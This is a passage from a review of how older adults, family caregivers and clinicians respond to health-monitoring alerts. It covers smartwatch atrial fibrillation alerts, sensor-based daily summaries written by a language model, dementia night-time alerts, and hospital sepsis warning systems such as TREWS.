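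Low follow-up also occurs outside Japan. Kakei and colleagues cite follow-up rates of 57% in the Apple Heart Study, 35% in the Fitbit Heart Study and 62% in the Huawei Heart Study. These rates depend heavily on what counts as follow-up. Apple and Fitbit users who were notified could get a free ECG patch to wear for a week, but Johnson and colleagues report that only 21% and 22% of them returned one for analysis.

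### Why feeling well is a poor check

People naturally check a surprising alert against how they feel. *Wearing Trust* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes older people in China doing this with their wearables over months of use. The check works well for some alerts, such as those for falls, because a person standing in the kitchen knows she has not just had a serious fall. It works badly for atrial fibrillation (AF), which often causes no symptoms.

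A missing symptom is strong evidence against a disease only if most people with the disease have the symptom. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of people with AF feel palpitations on the day of an alert, compared with 10% of people whose alert is false. If the chance of AF starts at 13%, palpitations raise it to 31%, but their absence lowers it only to 10%. So palpitations are a good reason to see a doctor promptly, but feeling fine should barely change how likely someone thinks AF is.

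The Omron participants seem to have given the absence of palpitations more weight than this. The evidence is imperfect because people reported their palpitations and their visits in the same questionnaire, up to three months later, and those who had discussed the alert with a doctor may have been more likely to remember palpitations. But according to earlier research that Kakei and colleagues cite, people with AF often do not see their symptoms as serious, which can delay their visits to hospital.

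Waiting for symptoms of atrial fibrillation (AF) can be dangerous because the first noticeable one may be a stroke. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly 20% of people who have an AF-related stroke learn they have AF at the time of the stroke or soon after. Monitoring can find cases earlier. In EQUAL, a randomised Dutch study described in the 2026 review *Atrial Fibrillation and Cognitive Decline*, giving older adults Apple Watches detected more AF than usual care did, including cases without symptoms.

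People can also ignore real symptoms because their watch has not sent an alert. Watches do not check for AF continuously. The version used in the Apple Heart Study analysed one minute of pulse data every two hours, then checked more often if the pulse looked irregular. It sent a notification only when five out of six samples were irregular. In the Fitbit study, only 68% of people whose ECG patch detected AF had a notification while they were in AF. Johnson and colleagues warn that the watches may therefore give people a false sense of security. The absence of an alert does not rule out a heart problem in someone with new palpitations.

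### What false alerts do to people

False alerts can make people feel worse, which is a reason not to send an alert whenever there is any chance of AF. Tran and colleagues studied this effect in the Pulsewatch trial, Ding and colleagues' US trial of watches for stroke survivors. In the first two weeks, 15 of the 85 people with watches received an AF alert. Ten of the 15 had no AF on the ECG patch they were wearing at the same time.

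Those ten people received 35 false alerts, including 13 for one person. In 19 cases, the heart rhythm was normal but the watch's pulse signal was noisy. Another 11 came from other irregular rhythms, such as early heartbeats, and the researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining five.

Participants completed questionnaires before and after the two weeks. After adjusting for starting scores, the ten people who received false alerts rated their physical health 7.5 points lower at the end than the 70 who received no alerts. Their confidence in managing their symptoms fell by 8.3 points relative to the others. Most of the effect came from the five people who received more than two false alerts. Their physical health ratings fell by 14 points, while ratings among those who received one or two fell by one point, which was not statistically significant.

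This pattern is consistent with false alerts making people feel unwell, but five people are too few to be confident. The analysis did not adjust for other differences between the groups, and it tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Some people may have felt worse because of the early heartbeats that set off their alerts. Tran and colleagues also found no significant change in anxiety, mental health or whether people took their medicines as prescribed.

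Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, found more signs of anxiety. They gave people in Michigan an Apple Watch and a blood pressure monitor and asked them to get in touch if either device indicated an irregular heartbeat. Of the 76 people they assessed after such an alert, 32 (42%) reported anxiety about it, mild for 26 and moderate for six. Only five of the 76 turned out to have atrial fibrillation, and doctors diagnosed one more over the next three years.

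The 42% figure probably overstates how often alerts make people anxious, because it includes only people who contacted the researchers, and worried people are more likely to do so. The researchers also did not measure participants' anxiety before the alert. The average age was only 50, and most of the alerts came from the blood pressure monitor rather than the watch. So the Michigan results do not really contradict those from Pulsewatch, since a person can worry about an alert on the day without becoming more anxious in general over two weeks.

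An unconfirmed alert is not always false, because AF may stop before anyone checks for it. In the Apple Heart Study, only 34% of people who returned a usable patch had AF on it, but the patch usually came some time after the notification. When a notification arrived while someone was wearing the patch, the ECG showed AF 84% of the time, according to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*. It is therefore more accurate for a doctor to say "We did not find AF this week" than "your watch was wrong", and it leaves the patient with a reason to take the next alert seriously.

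The Pulsewatch and Michigan devices are now several years old, and newer software may do better. Tran and colleagues reanalysed their own recordings with a machine-learning method that removes noise from the pulse signal, which reduced false alerts from 35 to six. They did not test whether people who received fewer false alerts felt better.

### What older adults want an alert to explain

When an alert reads only "possible AF", people have little besides their symptoms to help them judge whether it is right. In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people aged 65 to 78 what they would want a home AI system to tell them about its reminders and alerts. Twelve had mild cognitive impairment, and all but one took part with their spouse.

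The couples looked at storyboards about a fictional robot called Rosey. They chose one everyday reminder, such as a prompt to stretch, and one emergency, such as smoke in the kitchen. For each, they saw four explanations of why Rosey had spoken.

| Basis of the explanation | Example for the smoke alert |
|---|---|
| Past conversations | You mentioned last week that you forgot to turn off the stove |
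| Sensor data | The smoke detector went off and the kitchen is unusually hot |
| Recent activity | You went to the laundry room while food was still cooking |
| Confidence score | The system is 95% confident that it detected smoke |

For reminders, people tended to prefer explanations based on past conversations, which they found warm and caring. One woman compared the robot to "a motherly figure". In emergencies, they wanted short explanations based on sensor data. A man with mild cognitive impairment said he would be angry if "she's too sweet to me when my kitchen may be on fire". Another participant worried that repeated, overly polite warnings would make her husband feel worse about his failing memory.

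People also wanted to know how urgent an alert was and what would happen if they waited. One woman said a message that her husband might have fallen would only frighten her, but she would drop everything if it added that there had been a loud thud and then no movement for five minutes. The Omron message advised people to consult a doctor but apparently left out how soon they should go.

The confidence scores were the least popular explanations in both situations. Participants asked what the numbers were based on, and one felt that a precise percentage made the robot sound overconfident. A few, including some with technical backgrounds, were more open to the scores if they came with a reason or were put in plainer words.

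Sensor data did not convince everyone. One man asked what would happen if his watch went "fuzzy", as it often did when he sweated on walks. His concern was reasonable, since noisy signals caused more than half of the false alerts in Pulsewatch. His household suggested that the robot could admit that the watch had been wrong before and ask whether he felt all right, but his answer would not show whether an AF alert was correct.

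The interviews were exploratory, and nobody had to respond to a real alert. All the explanations were plausible, so the study can't show how people would react to a wrong explanation.

*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) tested some of the same ideas with 140 older Americans, whose average age was 66. It compared explanations based on sensor data with ones based on past conversations, again using storyboards. For emergencies, people rated the sensor-based explanations higher, but the gain in trust was only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. For everyday reminders, there was no clear difference, so the preference for past conversations may be weaker than the interviews suggested.

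Participants also trusted a warmly and politely worded assistant more than a blunt one, even though both gave the same facts. This may partly reflect a dislike of rudeness, because several people called the blunt assistant rude or condescending and there was no neutral version for comparison. But the result also means that designers can increase trust in an alert without making it more likely to be true or giving people more evidence about whether it is.

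### Whether explanations improve decisions

People's preferences do not show whether explanations improve their decisions. A good explanation should make people more likely to act on real alerts and less likely to act on false ones. Neither storyboard study measured this, but several recent experiments with other tasks have. Most of these experiments did not focus on older adults or health alerts, so their evidence is indirect.

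In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. When they saw only the advice, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. When they also saw explanations and a more detailed breakdown of the advice, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The extra information made them more willing to agree with the system, but no better at telling when it was right.

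This still improved their decisions overall, from 61.8% correct to 66.9%, because the advice was usually right. But if people behaved the same way with alerts that were right only 13% of the time, as in the Omron study, correct decisions would fall from about 47% to 41%. That calculation treats a missed case of AF and an unnecessary visit to the doctor as equally bad. If a missed case is more than about six times as bad, which is plausible, the explanations would still do more good than harm.

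Other experiments also found that explanations can persuade people whether or not the advice is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations led people with no experience of AI to accept 76.7% of correct suggestions and 73.3% of wrong ones. People who had used AI before were more discerning, accepting 51.1% of correct suggestions and 36.9% of wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely on questions it got wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

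Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8% but raised participants' confidence. Liking an explanation doesn't necessarily make people more likely to follow the advice, either. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) valued the explanations and spent longer looking at them, but were no more or less likely to accept the system's recommendations.

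Some kinds of explanation do seem to help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from a question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. This supports some older adults' preference for concrete sensor readings, although evidence in a quiz question is easier to check than a reading from a watch. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the system gave reasons for its advice when people trusted it too little, and reasons why it might be wrong when they trusted it too much. Both types of explanation improved decisions in most of the tasks. An AF alert could similarly tell people that most single alerts are false, but that feeling well does not rule out AF.

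The participants who disliked confidence scores may also have been right. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect automated aid to avoid collisions between simulated ships. They followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when they were told beforehand what information it used. Showing a confidence estimate with each recommendation did not help.

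## What family caregivers do with alerts and daily summaries

A relative who receives an alert cannot feel the symptom behind it. The daughter of the woman with the mattress sensor may be at work or hundreds of miles away, and she has to choose between calling, visiting and waiting. Relatives and friends in the US smart-home study answered only about 8% of the alerts they received.

Calling is usually the easiest option, but it doesn't always show whether there is an emergency. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alert reporting no movement all morning has an 8% chance of being a real emergency, and that someone in an emergency would miss 90% of calls. If the mother usually misses 30% of calls because she is hard of hearing, an unanswered call raises the chance of an emergency to only 21%. If she usually misses 5%, it raises the chance to 61%, and the daughter should probably ask a neighbour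 to knock.

Relatives often know such habits better than a monitoring service does. Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, interviewed 16 family caregivers in three English council areas, where many of the people with sensors had dementia. One caregiver described an afternoon when her mother left the house, which would have looked normal to a stranger. The daughter knew it was highly unusual in the circumstances, and it turned out to need an emergency response.

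Calls work less well when the person has dementia. According to *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions*, a 2026 interview study of carers with jobs, some people with dementia cannot hear the phone properly or forget how to use it. Frequent calls can also strain the relationship because the person feels patronised. One son in the English evaluation saw that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes, so he rang her. She had been looking to see who was passing. He told her not to do it again, although he thought the real problem was her loneliness.

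### Daily summaries for one mother and son

A daily summary can give relatives more context than a single alert. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examines summaries written by a language model. The researchers, mainly at Northeastern University in the US, first interviewed two older women and 12 relatives of older people, and showed them four days of summaries about a stranger who lived alone.

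The relatives liked the summaries but mostly wanted more detail, especially about why something had happened. When one summary mentioned a lost Wi-Fi connection, a granddaughter wanted to know whether the person or the device was responsible. Relatives also compared the summaries with what they knew about their families. One said a busy morning would be unusual for her grandmother, who was normally active in the early afternoon.

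Both older women said they would happily share everything, and one called herself "an open book". The researchers doubted that anyone could tell from a stranger's data how they would feel about sharing their own, so they tried the summaries with a real family for three months in 2026.

To produce the text, the software first turns each sensor reading into a simple sentence, for example that the phone was connected to Wi-Fi between two times. It puts these sentences in order, and a language model condenses each hour into a short summary. A group of language-model agents then receives a request for each topic, such as activity or health, chooses the relevant data, writes and runs code to retrieve them, and drafts a paragraph. Finally, the software combines the paragraphs under a one-sentence overview.

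The sample summaries used data from a watch, a phone and a voice assistant. The mother in the three-month study had no smartphone, so her summaries used data from a watch and 33 home sensors. Seventeen of these detected motion, 12 detected when things like doors, drawers and the fridge opened, and four measured the power used by appliances such as the television.

With this method, the model writes its own sentences instead of using templates, as the summaries for clinicians do. It can describe almost anything in the data, but it can also write things the data do not support. In earlier tests, the two systems behind the summaries had factual accuracies of 91% and 88%. If each statement had a 90% chance of being right and errors were independent, about a third of ten-statement summaries would contain no errors.

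The mother was 81, healthy and independent, and lived alone with her dog. Her son lived 20 minutes away by car and usually phoned on Sundays. Each morning she had about an hour to delete sentences from the daily summary or block it entirely before the system sent it to him. If she did nothing, it went out unchanged.

The system delivered summaries on 90 of 93 days. The mother logged in on 86 of those days (95.6%) and the son on 81 (90.0%). They checked much more regularly than the older people in the Missouri project, few of whom kept checking their own data. But the researchers paid the pair and interviewed them often, and the son said he opened the summaries partly to give useful feedback. In the last 23 days, after the interviews had become monthly, he still logged in on 78% of days, and both asked to keep the summaries when the study ended.

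These figures come from one mother and son, so they can't show how other families would respond or whether summaries improve anyone's care. The son never had to act on an emergency, so his logins show that he looked at the summaries but not what he would have done with bad news. The summary arrived at about nine in the morning, so if his mother had fallen at ten, he might not have known until the next day unless he had checked the live step count on the same web page.

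### How correct sentences gave the wrong impression

On 3 June, the summary described the mother as "mostly sedentary", with light activity around the home and probably some cooking. At first she told the researchers that the summaries were inaccurate. When she reviewed several days of them with the researchers, she found only one factual error, about whether she had gone back to sleep one morning. Her real objection was that the summaries made it look as if "I do absolutely nothing", when she walked her dog three times on most days and joined in activities outside her flat.

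The cause was uneven sensing. Several motion and door sensors covered the kitchen, but when she went out, the system had only a sensor near the front door and her watch's step count, which did not distinguish indoor from outdoor steps. If half an hour of cooking triggers 20 readings and a 45-minute walk triggers two, one when she leaves and one when she returns, then three walks would produce only six readings in over two hours. A model that writes most about the activities with the most readings will describe her as spending her day in the kitchen.

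Li and colleagues instructed the model to always mention when the mother left or returned home, and gave it her 30-day averages so that it could identify when she was moving little by her own standards. Both she and her son thought this helped. The son said that it was a good sign when she left the house, but that he learned little from knowing she was at home.

Next, the researchers gave the model her usual routine and a calendar of events in her community, which caused it to start reporting things that had not happened. The table shows some of the mismatches from the three months.

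| Summary | What she said had happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sedentary | She had walked the dog and been out | Few sensors covered time outside |
| A restful day | She was ill and felt miserable | Sitting still looked like rest |
| An afternoon nap | She was at the doctor's | The model relied on her routine |
| A yoga class | She did not go | The class was on the calendar |
| Awake at 4 a.m. | She was asleep | The dog left her bed during a storm |

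The invented nap is more worrying than the missing dog walks because relatives need to know when a routine has changed, and a model that fills gaps with the usual routine can hide the change. The researchers then told the model to indicate whether the sensor data confirmed each activity. This is a sensible fix, though it makes the text longer and more tentative.

The study used GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and a better model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But even a perfect model could not describe an outing that the sensors barely recorded, or infer a fever from data showing a woman sitting still. On the day the summary described as restful, her son found out she was ill because she messaged him that she couldn't stop coughing.

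### How fear of being misread changed what she shared

The mother had agreed beforehand to share every kind of information, but when the summaries began to highlight changes in her heart rate, she worried that her son would think something was wrong. The readings themselves did not embarrass her. She told the researchers that her heart rate rose only for a few minutes at a time and that a doctor had just found her blood pressure excellent.

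Her son was not worried when a summary showed a low of 54 beats per minute at four in the morning. He assumed she had been asleep and gave it a thumbs-up. He liked that the software pointed out changes he would probably have missed. But she did not know this, because they had not spoken on the phone for about two weeks. She later said he had never really told her whether he found the summaries useful.

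Soon afterwards she deleted a sentence about a heart-rate spike above her usual range. Over the three months she deleted ten sentences, on three different days. These were few, and the spike was probably harmless, but they show a problem with letting people edit their own summaries. The sentences most likely to worry a relative are also the most likely to matter, so a person who deletes them to avoid a fuss may remove the first sign of an illness.

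The son could not see whether she had deleted anything. He once wondered whether that was why a summary was short, and said he would not mind if it was. A note saying that she had removed something would be more honest, but it might alarm him more than the sentence she removed. Where possible, it seems better for her to add a comment, such as "My heart rate went up because I was carrying shopping", so that he gets both the reading and the explanation.

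Misunderstandings arose even though the pair had a relaxed relationship and no serious illness or conflict to deal with. Li and colleagues suggest that such misunderstandings could be more serious when someone has dementia, but a study of one family can't show how common they are.

### Asking the older person for an explanation

An earlier prototype also lets older people give their own account of what happened, but only after the caregiver has received an alert. Lee, Siewiorek and Bernardino (2023) designed it after a discussion with four family caregivers and describe it in *Investigating an Intelligent System to Monitor & Explain Abnormal Activity Patterns*.

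The caregiver first sees a brief notification of what was unusual, such as too many trips to the toilet, and when it happened. The caregiver can then ask the software for details, such as how often the person went. If that is not enough, the software waits until the older person is resting and asks them a question by voice or text, and the older person decides what to share.

The prototype could generate many of these conversations. It treats an activity as abnormal if its duration, frequency or starting hour falls outside the range that covers 90% of the person's usual values. If the three measures varied independently, about 27% of ordinary activities would count as abnormal. Lee and colleagues report 89% accuracy at detecting abnormal activities, but they measured accuracy against these statistical labels, not against illness. The data came from 21 days in the home of one 57-year-old man.

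Five professional caregivers from a day care centre and five people aged 60 to 79 watched a video of the system. The older people liked being able to decide how much to reveal beyond the first notification, and all five were willing to use the system. The caregivers thought it could help them respond faster, but doubted that it would work with many residents in one building. One older participant worried that waiting for a reply could delay help for someone too ill to answer.

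Nobody used the system in daily life, and none of the older people lived alone, so their approval is only weak evidence that the conversations would work. One of the family caregivers described a father who lay on the floor for an hour after a fall and kept it from his child. A system that let him decide whether to share the fall would have respected his wishes but left him in danger. It therefore makes sense to send alerts about possible falls straight to a caregiver, and to ask the older person first about slower changes such as poor sleep.

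### Alerts about people with dementia

Caregivers of people with dementia often have more to gain from alerts, because the person they care for may be unable to call for help or explain what happened. *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies* (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025) tested a system designed to detect people leaving the house at night or leaving a door open. Over 365 nights in 94 UK households, it produced 200 alerts, an average of about one per household every six months. Sixty-one households had none, and the other 33 averaged about six each.

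The researchers confirmed 91% of the alerts as night-time outings and classed 15% as routine, so roughly three quarters were for real and unusual outings. People stayed out for an average of two hours and 40 minutes. Waking a caregiver six times a year to detect such outings seems reasonable. But Serban and colleagues tested how well the system detected outings, not how quickly anyone responded or whether caregivers slept better.

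The evidence on sleep comes mainly from interviews. In *Sleep at home for older persons with dementia and their caregivers* (2025), caregivers described staying alert all day and night, and worry could affect even the sleep of relatives who lived elsewhere. *A Taxonomy of Mental Health and Technology Needs for Alzheimer's and Dementia* (Shaik et al., 2026) reports that monitoring at night let some caregivers sleep or step away while still feeling in control. This is plausible, but measuring caregivers' sleep with and without the alerts would be useful.

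A study in Taiwan measured how caregivers coped when nurses dealt with the alerts first. In *Effect of a Smart Clothes–Assisted Care System for Persons Living With Dementia* (Sung, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people with dementia wore a sensor vest day and night for six months, and another 30 received usual care. The system alerted a nurse if, for example, the person spent more than 15 minutes in the bathroom or left home. The nurse then contacted the family and suggested what to do.

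Caregivers in the vest group felt better prepared after six months, by about two points on a 32-point scale. They scored 0.39 points higher than the other group on balancing care with the rest of their lives, on a scale from 1 to 3. But they had started about 0.2 points higher, and the remaining difference was partly because the other group got worse. Depression scores did not differ between the groups.

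These gains are modest, and the nurses may have contributed more to them than the vest did. The nurses checked in every three days and gave advice on problems such as restlessness at night. The researchers did not assign families to the groups at random. Of 334 eligible pairs, 274 declined to take part, some because they found it inconvenient or did not have enough family members to help. The most overstretched caregivers may therefore be missing from the results.

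In a randomised Canadian trial, *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies' Influence on Home Care Clients' Ability to Stay*, Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025) compared 105 older home-care clients who received sensors with 208 who did not. About a third of the clients had dementia. The alerts went only to a family member or friend, who decided whether to call, visit or involve a professional.

The trial did not find that sensors clearly delayed moves to long-term care, which included hospital stays while waiting for a place. In Ontario, the rate of such moves was 30% lower with sensors, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 70% reduction to a 40% increase. In Nova Scotia, the rate was 10% higher with sensors, and that estimate was even less certain. The trial recruited fewer than the planned 480 pairs, so it may have been too small to detect a useful benefit.

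There are good reasons to expect a small effect in these families. More than 80% of the Ontario caregivers lived with the person they cared for, so they would already have known what many of the alerts reported. They also provided well over 100 hours of care a week on average, and caregivers in both provinces already had burden scores around the threshold for high burden. Alerts can notify these caregivers of a problem, but they don't help with the work of providing care.

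### Reassurance, extra work and surveillance

Many relatives find monitoring reassuring. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a 2025 review, found that studies described remote monitoring as useful or desirable more often than any other feature, although only 19 of 58 mentioned it. In the English evaluation, sensors allowed one man with worsening dementia to keep living alone after he refused all professional help at home.

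The reassurance may not last long. One English caregiver checked every night that his mother was in her bed or chair and that the front door was shut. He said he could breathe easily "until I look at the app again". Because the app is always available, a caregiver who used to worry occasionally can come to feel obliged to check it regularly. The mother in the Northeastern study came to expect her son to look at the summary every day to make sure she had woken up.

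Monitoring also changes caregivers' work. One caregiver told Wherton and colleagues that she no longer had to make routine calls to check that the person was all right, which left more time for medical appointments, housing and transport. But families also had to change batteries, put fallen sensors back on the wall and reconnect unplugged equipment. In one council area, long-term monitoring depended entirely on relatives, and a staff member feared that exhausted families would stop keeping up with it.

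False or trivial alerts would add to caregivers' strain. In *Acceptability of Wearable Digital Devices for Remote Continuous Mobility Monitoring*, a 2026 study of Parkinson's disease, one caregiver said an oversensitive device would make her more anxious. Another did not want an alert every ten minutes and preferred to check trends when he chose. A daily summary suits that preference, as long as urgent alerts still arrive immediately.

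The evidence about surveillance comes from individual accounts, some of them troubling. One English family told a woman with dementia that her sensors were property alarms because they thought the real explanation would confuse her. Another relative installed cameras and told the woman about them, but did not think she understood that family members could watch her. The relative said she "would be mortified". In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* (2025), a son who had put a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable seeing her change her clothes.

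Relatives can lose control of the data too. One English family believed that sensor data made their grandmother's wandering look less dangerous than it was, and that social care staff gave the data more weight than the family's concerns. An incomplete record can make someone look less active than she is, as with the missing dog walks, but it can also make her look safer.

Consent is especially difficult when monitoring captures speech. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) describes how the writer Steven Blum monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with a device that records coughs, toilet flushes and parts of private conversations. Blum sought his father's consent, but asks whether someone that old can fully understand what he is agreeing to. Age alone is a poor reason for doubt, since the 81-year-old mother understood her summaries well enough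 to correct them. Dementia raises a stronger doubt, and families can prepare for it by agreeing early on who may see which data and what would justify adding a camera.

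## Why clinicians act on some alerts and dismiss others

Clinicians can do more about an alert than relatives can, because they can examine the patient, order tests and start treatment. But they have other patients and many other alerts to deal with. The best evidence on how they choose which alerts to act on comes from hospital sepsis alerts, since the software can log whether a doctor answered, what the doctor decided and when treatment began.

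### Sepsis and why hours matter

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure falls dangerously low. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) cites estimates of 1.7 million US cases a year and up to 270,000 deaths. Doctors have no single reliable test for sepsis, and early signs such as fever, a fast pulse or confusion have many other causes.

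Sepsis treatment usually starts with antibiotics, often with intravenous fluids. According to MDedge's *Prediction models in sepsis*, mortality rises by 4% to 9% for every hour of delay. These are relative increases, so a two-hour delay would raise a patient's 10% risk of dying to about 11% or 12%.

Not every patient with suspected sepsis needs antibiotics at once. International guidelines base the timing on how probable sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025, *Mortality and Antibiotic Timing in Deep Learning-Derived Surviving Sepsis Campaign Risk Groups*). A doctor who spends an hour examining a stable patient before prescribing may be following the guidelines, even if the response looks slow in the alert log.

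### The TREWS deployment at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, test results, notes and medical history. Johns Hopkins introduced it at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area, and Johns Hopkins researchers analysed the alerts from April 2018 to March 2020.

TREWS alerted clinicians to possible sepsis with an icon in their list of patients, without interrupting their work. Clicking the icon opened a page showing why the system had flagged the patient and which sepsis treatments had already started. A doctor or advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, then recorded whether they thought the patient had sepsis. Nurses could screen an alert first and pass it on.

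The system flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters (6.7%), including 82% of the 9,805 that the researchers later classified as sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated.

The other 62% were not all mistakes. The published figures allow a rough comparison between the clinicians' decisions and the researchers' later classification:

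| Clinician's decision | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | about 5,300 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and about a quarter of the others, so they were not simply agreeing with the software. When they dismissed an alert, they were right about seven times out of eight. This may slightly overstate their accuracy, because the researchers' definition of sepsis required orders that indicated a suspected infection. Clinicians who dismissed an alert were less likely to place those orders, so some patients whose sepsis they missed may have been counted as not having it.

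An evaluation rate of 89% is very high for a hospital alert. Smith, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, quotes an adviser to the American Medical Association who credits the explanations on the TREWS page for it. The explanations may have contributed, but nobody compared TREWS with a version that lacked them. The hospitals also recruited clinicians to champion the system, trained staff before switching it on, and sent weekly emails about how people were using it. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers have a financial interest in TREWS.

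### Who answered, and which patients they missed

In an analysis of 3,775 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any order for antibiotics, clinicians evaluated 80% of the alerts within three hours. After adjusting for other factors, emergency department staff were 22% more likely to do so than staff elsewhere in the hospital. Clinicians who had recently used the tool were also 22% more likely to do so than those who had not.

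Emergency staff see many patients they know little about and use the computer system constantly, so an alert is more informative and easier to notice. The result for recent users is harder to interpret, because clinicians may have learned from using TREWS that its alerts were worth answering, or those who already liked it may have used it more.

Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert in time if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. A high number of new admissions in the previous three hours made no clear difference. This suggests that frequent alerts, and not just a busy ward, wore clinicians down, although recent admissions are a crude measure of workload.

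Clinicians sometimes failed to recognise sepsis even when they responded to an alert promptly. Among 2,463 patients with sepsis who were evaluated promptly and went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians dismissed 712 alerts (29%). Dismissals were more likely on evening and night shifts. The researchers suspect that staff were busier then and found it quicker to dismiss an alert than to confirm it and complete the paperwork.

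Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked typical signs of sepsis. This is the most worrying pattern, because an alert can add the most information about these patients. If someone has a fever, low blood pressure and an obvious infection, the doctor probably suspects sepsis already.

Suppose half of all alerts for patients with typical signs are correct, but without an alert the doctor would have started treatment only 20 minutes later. Responding promptly then saves an average of 10 minutes per alert. Now suppose only 10% of alerts for patients without typical signs are correct, but the doctor would otherwise take six hours to recognise those cases. Responding promptly to these alerts saves an average of 36 minutes each, even though they are wrong far more often.

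A doctor can be right that an atypical patient probably does not have sepsis and still be wrong to dismiss the alert without a second look. Repeating a blood test or examining the patient again in an hour may be better than treating immediately or dismissing the alert. Clinicians had to record whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so some of the 712 dismissals may have been correct at the time even if the patient developed sepsis later.

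### Whether alerts speed up treatment

When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. The researchers adjusted for age, symptoms, severity and other factors.

The link between confirming a sepsis alert and ordering antibiotics earlier does not establish that the alert caused the earlier order. Doctors confirm an alert because they think the patient has sepsis, and that belief would lead them to prescribe antibiotics anyway. For example, if an alert had no effect, doctors might still confirm it in 70 obvious cases and order antibiotics after an hour, but dismiss it in 30 less obvious cases and order antibiotics after three hours, once the patients got worse. Confirmation would then be associated with treatment two hours earlier. Statistical adjustment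 helps only if the medical record includes whatever made some cases more obvious.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes an analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis in which confirming a TREWS alert within three hours was associated with mortality 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. If each hour of delay in giving antibiotics raises mortality by 4% to 9%, giving them 1.85 hours earlier would reduce it by only about 7% to 15%. The larger reduction in the analysis could reflect other improvements in care, differences between the patients or chance, since the range of uncertainty around the 18.7% figure was 9.4% to 27.0%.

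Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing patients whose clinicians could see the alert with patients whose clinicians could not. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two that found some benefit. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received standard care, either alone or with a warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The flag and message cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. They also raised the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days from 22.5 to 24.1 days. The trial cannot show how much of this was due to the flag and how much to the pharmacist.

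In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert increased the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46, which *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* notes was not a significant difference. Most patients without the alert were already receiving antibiotics quickly, so the alert could save little time.

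In a third trial, summarised in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Scott and colleagues switched on a septic-shock alert at different sites in random order and found no benefit. The main treatment outcome was 39.0% in one period and 38.9% in the other, and the alert had no material effect on shock or time to antibiotics. Alerts can therefore cause earlier treatment, but they do not reliably do so.

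Results may depend on what an alert requires staff to do. The same review describes a study by Gallo and colleagues in which an alert for general deterioration required a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient. The researchers compared patients whose risk scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should have been very similar. The alert and discussion together reduced the share of patients who needed escalated care by 10.4 percentage points.

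Another approach is to activate the hospital's rapid response team automatically, without waiting for the ward to respond. Xi (2026) describes such a system in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. Activations rose and inpatient deaths fell afterward, but this was only an association, and the alerts were not specific to sepsis.

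### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose medical records software serves over half of US patients, released a sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but outside evaluations were disappointing. In one evaluation of 38,455 hospitalisations, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its positive predictions were correct. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* also reports these results.

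These figures may overstate the model's performance. When a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues excluded cases clinicians had already recognised, the model's positive predictive value was 5% and it missed 80% of high-risk cases, according to MDedge. One reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A patient's score could rise because a doctor had just started treatment, so the alert would be correct but too late to help. TREWS left antibiotics out of its calculations.

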